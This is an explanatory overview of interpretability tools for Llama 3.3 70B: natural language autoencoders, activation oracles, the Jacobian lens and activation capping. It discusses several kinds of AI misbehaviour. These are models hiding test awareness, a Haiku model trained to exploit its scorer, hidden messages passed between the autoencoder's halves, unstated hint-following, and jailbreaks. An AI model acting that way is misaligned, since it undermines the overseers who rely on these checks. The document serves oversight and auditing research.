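In the injection experiments, models had to report what was in their activations. Anthropic published two tools in 2026 that read activations without such reports. A natural language autoencoder writes a description of an activation, and the Jacobian lens lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to say. A third tool, the assistant axis, is a direction in activation space used to monitor and limit changes in a model's persona. All three are available for Llama 3.3 70B, but Anthropic made most of its findings with the autoencoders and the lens on Claude, and only a few have a counterpart on Llama.

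### From activation to text and back

To build a natural language autoencoder (NLA), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two modified copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with a placeholder token. The researchers replace the vector that would normally enter the first layer at this token with the activation h, multiplied by a constant, and the verbalizer writes a short text z about it. The other copy, the reconstructor, ends at the layer that h came from. It reads only the text and computes a vector R(z) from it. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two vectors:

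L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers first scale every activation to length 1. They train the reconstructor by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer's reward is −‖h − R(z)‖², where h is the activation, z is its description, and R(z) is the activation reconstructed from that description. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely.

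This loss doesn't require the text to be readable, so both copies start by training on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of ordinary documents, and a penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving far from this starting point. Some early runs without the summaries ended in garbled text even though reconstruction improved. The two copies could also hide a code in normal-looking text, but the researchers found little sign of this. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse.

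The usual measure of quality is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. If the activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.1, the FVE is 0.8. Training on the summaries alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The finished versions for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8.

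Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA needs no labelled examples of the concepts to look for, but its output is text instead of a list of features that someone has to interpret. The reconstructor also lets researchers test a description by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ends in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description already mentioned "rabbit", the word Opus usually uses to end the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description. They then converted both versions into vectors and steered Opus with the difference. This worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". The description therefore captured, at least in part, something that influences the output.

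### The version for Llama 3.3 70B

Anthropic has released NLAs for four open models. The one for Llama 3.3 70B reads layer 53 of 80 and has an FVE of 0.80, according to *Llama-3.3-70B-NLA-L53-av* (2026), a page on the model-hosting site Featherless. The FVE is 0.752 for Qwen2.5-7B at layer 20 (Hugging Face's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*) and 0.763 for Gemma 3 27B at layer 41 (*nla-gemma3-27b-L41-av*). All three figures are for the training data, half chats and half web text.

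Llama's FVE of 0.80 is at the top of the range for Claude, but this does not show that its descriptions are as good as Claude's, because the training texts differ and Anthropic chose a separate training budget for each Claude model. Even among the Claude models, FVE is a poor guide to usefulness. Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the two Haiku models throughout training, yet its NLA did best on four of five tests of what a reader can learn from the descriptions. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found a similar mismatch during training on Qwen3-8B. After the first 100 of 500 training steps, reconstruction continued to improve, but descriptions became less informative about how the model solved maths problems and when a book was written.

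Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared all four released NLAs more directly in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They gave a language model only the description of an activation and had it answer questions about the original text, pick the true continuation from ten candidates, and predict whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Another judge compared each claim in the description with the original text. All figures in the table are percentages, and the one for behaviour is an F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

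| Target model | Questions about the text | True continuation | Model's behaviour | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 98.0 | 82.7 | 92.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.4 | 83.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7 | 98.2 | 84.1 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 | 99.0 | 65.1 | 76.4 |

Anthropic reported about 78% to 86% for Claude on questions about the text and 93% to 98% on continuations, so the Llama version is roughly level with the Claude versions on these two measures. But Anthropic has not released its evaluation code, so the two sets of tests may differ in difficulty. The Llama version is not generally better than the smaller open versions, and it is much worse at predicting behaviour.

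High scores on these tests do not show that an NLA gives an auditor new information, because the judge did not see the original text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that a language model given the full text would also do well on their tests. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which NLAs and several other tools did not improve on reading the transcript alone for predicting how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour.

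Reading activations with an NLA also takes much more compute than applying a probe. At 16 bits, Llama and its verbalizer each need 140 GB of memory. The reconstructor, which has 47 billion parameters according to Hugging Face's *NLA Models*, adds 94 GB, for a total of 374 GB. The released verbalizers generate about 130 tokens for each activation. Researchers without the hardware can use the Llama and Gemma 3 27B versions through Neuronpedia, with a default limit of 120 requests an hour (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders*).

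### Invented details and how to check them

In the Llama version, more than three quarters of the claims have no support in the text or contradict it. Researchers call such inventions confabulation. Lek and colleagues give an example from the Qwen version, in which the text is about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveys that the passage reveals someone's real name, but it supplies several made-up names, including Kristopher Ellis. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in Opus 4.6, where claims about a text's theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations.

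The 76.4% for Llama could include correct claims about the model's thinking, so it is not an error rate for such claims. If Llama silently suspected that a prompt was a test and the description included this suspicion, the judge would find no support for it in the prompt and count the claim as unsupported. The figure still shows that a single specific claim is weak evidence.

Auditors can check a claim in several ways. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the last ten tokens of each text separately and found that claims that recurred across tokens were more likely to be true. They also deleted single claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average, but the results varied too much to show whether an individual claim was true. For important conclusions, they used independent evidence, such as sparse autoencoder features, steering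 or the training data. For example, when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model treated the user as a Russian speaker. The team then found training examples that paired translated English prompts with untranslated answers.

Better reconstruction doesn't seem to reduce confabulation. In the Claude versions, the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs for three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and found that an index of unsupported claims and writing errors rose with FVE (correlations of 0.78 to 0.96). The loss rewards any wording that helps the reconstructor, whether or not it is true.

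Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims and penalised false ones during a short final stage of training, which made the descriptions of Qwen3-8B considerably more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Lek and colleagues limited the growth of confabulation with a different reconstruction loss. Both improvements were made on models with at most 12 billion parameters, so the released Llama version has neither.

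### Hidden words, unspoken reasoning and test awareness

The best evidence that the Llama version reveals more than the text does comes from Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They fine-tuned copies of the four open models to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it, then applied the released verbalizers, which had not been trained on activations from these copies. The descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions, depending on the copy.

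A verbalizer might have guessed the word from the prompt, so the researchers compared copies with different secrets on identical prompts that contained none of the words. Each copy's own word appeared at 12% to 25% of positions in these prompts and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%, so the information must have come from the activations. This confirms, for Llama 3.3 70B as well as the smaller models, that an NLA can reveal information that a model encodes but does not output. It also supports Anthropic's informal observation that NLAs still work after a model is trained further. As in *AuditBench*, though, the narrow training may have made the secrets easier to find.

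Fewer of the descriptions of Llama's activations were about deception. On a set of honest and dishonest transcripts, only 2.3% were about lying, although those were eight times as common inside the reply in question as elsewhere. Torrielli and colleagues also found that an auditor doesn't have to describe every token. On three of their four datasets, describing only the 5% of positions that looked most promising from the chat's structure was at least 95.8% as likely to produce a relevant description as describing every position.

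NLAs are less reliable for describing reasoning. In an informal test, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B answered about 900 competition maths problems immediately, and NLAs described the last activation before each answer. The descriptions sometimes mentioned a sensible method or an intermediate result, but they rarely formed a coherent solution and did not reliably predict the answer. Results for Llama and Gemma were similar and much better than those for Qwen. The verbalizers may have inferred the problem and the answer from the activation and fabricated the steps between them.

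Anthropic's most prominent use of NLAs is to detect when a model suspects a test without mentioning it. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the descriptions indicated this on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. In Opus 4.6, the measure rose when researchers steered the model towards test awareness and fell or stayed the same when they made the prompts more realistic. The NLA still missed cases in a scenario that tests whether a model will resort to blackmail. Opus mentioned its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer.

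Neither Lek nor Torrielli and their colleagues tested this use on Llama. Researchers could test it by running the NLA and the existing test-awareness probes for Llama 3.3 70B on the same prompts. Anthropic also trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Auditing agents with an NLA could discover this motive without access to the training data, while a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help them. This finding still needs a test at 70 billion parameters, and the 56 altered Llama models in *AuditBench* would be suitable for a similar comparison.

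### Activation oracles

Users of an NLA cannot choose what its description covers. They can ask specific questions of an activation oracle, another type of language model that reads activations, such as which language a text is in. To train one, researchers need questions whose answers they already know, for example because an instruction in the prompt determines them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned the verbalizer for Opus 4.6 into an oracle by training it on such questions. This oracle did better than one trained directly from Opus. But a simpler preparation, training the model to reproduce the tokens just before an activation, often worked as well and took less compute. More NLA training did not always improve the oracle.

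The question can bias an oracle's answer. Rewording it changed scores by up to 10%, and some answers were made up but stated confidently. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, a "yes" may be a plausible guess, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian does so without such a hint. These experiments were run on Opus 4.6, so they do not show how well an oracle would work on Llama 3.3 70B.

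### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives a list of words instead of a description. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It refines the logit lens, which applies the output matrix W_U directly to an earlier layer's activation and so assumes that a concept has the same direction in every layer. The J-lens first multiplies the activation by a matrix that translates it into the coordinates of the last layer:

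Jₗ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t]

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U · norm(Jₗ hₗ))

The derivative measures how a small change to the residual stream at layer l and position t would alter the final vector at position t′. The average covers 1,000 prompts, all positions t, and every t′ from t onwards. Replacing Jₗ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

Including later positions matters because a model often represents a concept that it will not use in the next word. For example, a model needs the concept "spider" to answer how many legs the animal that spins webs has, but it should output "eight". On Neuronpedia, "spiders" is at the top of a Qwen model's J-lens list for this question.

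Averaging over many prompts is meant to separate an activation's general tendency to make the model say a word from its effect in one context. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that an average Jacobian can behave unlike any of the Jacobians that went into it, and shows this on four open models. The list therefore shows what an activation would tend to make the model say across many contexts, which may differ from its effect in the prompt under study. The lens also covers only single-token concepts, and its output is mostly noise in about the first third of the layers.

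Gurnee and colleagues argue that the concepts the lens finds form a small workspace, similar to one that some neuroscientists propose for the brain. Claude can report these concepts, hold them in mind on request and use them in several kinds of reasoning. When the researchers suppress the workspace, Claude still writes fluently but struggles with more complex reasoning.

### Workspace results on open models

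The strongest evidence on open models comes from a public review of the paper, written at Anthropic's request. The reviewer and two junior researchers built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 prompts and reproduced several of the experiments. Computing the matrix takes roughly one backward pass per prompt for each entry of the residual-stream vector. For Llama 3.3 70B, this gives

1,000 prompts: 1,000 × 8,192 ≈ 8.2 million passes

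25 prompts: 25 × 8,192 ≈ 205,000 passes

In Anthropic's own tests, ten prompts worked almost as well as 1,000, a saving that matters for large models. The review team also built a lens for a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters from four prompts, in about an hour on eight GPUs. The lens gave reasonable results, but the team did not check them closely.

One result was less clear in Qwen than in Claude. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might first find "France" and then "Paris". Researchers can test this by swapping the amounts of two J-lens directions in an activation, such as those for "France" and "Italy". In the relevant layers of Claude, swapping the intermediate concept changed the answer much more effectively than swapping the answer itself. This suggests that Claude uses the intermediate concept, because the two swaps should have had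 similar effects if "France" and "Paris" merely shared a general "Frenchness". In some of the prompts the reviewer examined in Qwen, the two swaps were about equally effective.

The same team also discovered that Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared in Qwen's list after ambiguous sentences, often shortly before "song" or "poem". Suppressing them made it harder for the model to work out the context. The reviewer considers the lens good for suggesting explanations but less suitable for confirming them. A separate test on Qwen2.5-7B fits this view. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting hints that the model had followed without saying so, compared with 0.690 for a classifier that used only word counts. That lead was smaller than the margin the tester had set in advance.

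Neuronpedia offers ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest of which is Llama 70B, but the detailed reproduction of the workspace results is on a 27-billion-parameter model. Neuronpedia reports that swaps were easy to overdo in smaller models, where changing fewer layers was enough. This may mean that larger models are harder to disturb, as the recoveries of Llama 3.3 70B from steering also suggest, but Neuronpedia gives no measurements. Smaller models also have fewer layers, so changing the same number of layers alters a larger share of the model.

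### The assistant axis

A chat model normally behaves as a helpful assistant, but a long conversation or a manipulative prompt can draw it into another role. The assistant axis is a direction in the model's activations that represents how close the model is to its usual persona. One way to compute it is to subtract the model's average activation when playing other characters from its average activation as an assistant.

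Ordinary steering along this axis would change every activation by the same amount. Activation capping changes only those that have moved too far from the assistant persona. If v is a vector of length 1 that points towards the persona and τ is the limit, a simple version is

h′ = h + max(0, τ − v · h) v

With a limit of 5, the method leaves an activation at 7 along the axis unchanged and moves one at 3 up to 5 without changing its other components. It should therefore have little effect in normal conversations.

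Unlike the workspace results, capping has a public demonstration on Llama 70B itself. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, describe the demonstration as a collaboration between Neuronpedia and Anthropic. Users can compare the normal and capped models on prepared conversations or their own prompts. According to Chanin and colleagues, the capped model is better at avoiding harmful and sycophantic answers and at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), but it is not unbreakable.

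The demonstration shows that a change along one direction can alter a 70-billion-parameter model's behavior throughout a conversation, but prepared examples can't show how often this happens. To measure that, researchers would need to run a fixed set of jailbreaks and ordinary requests with and without the cap. Running the same test on smaller models could show whether the effect depends on size.
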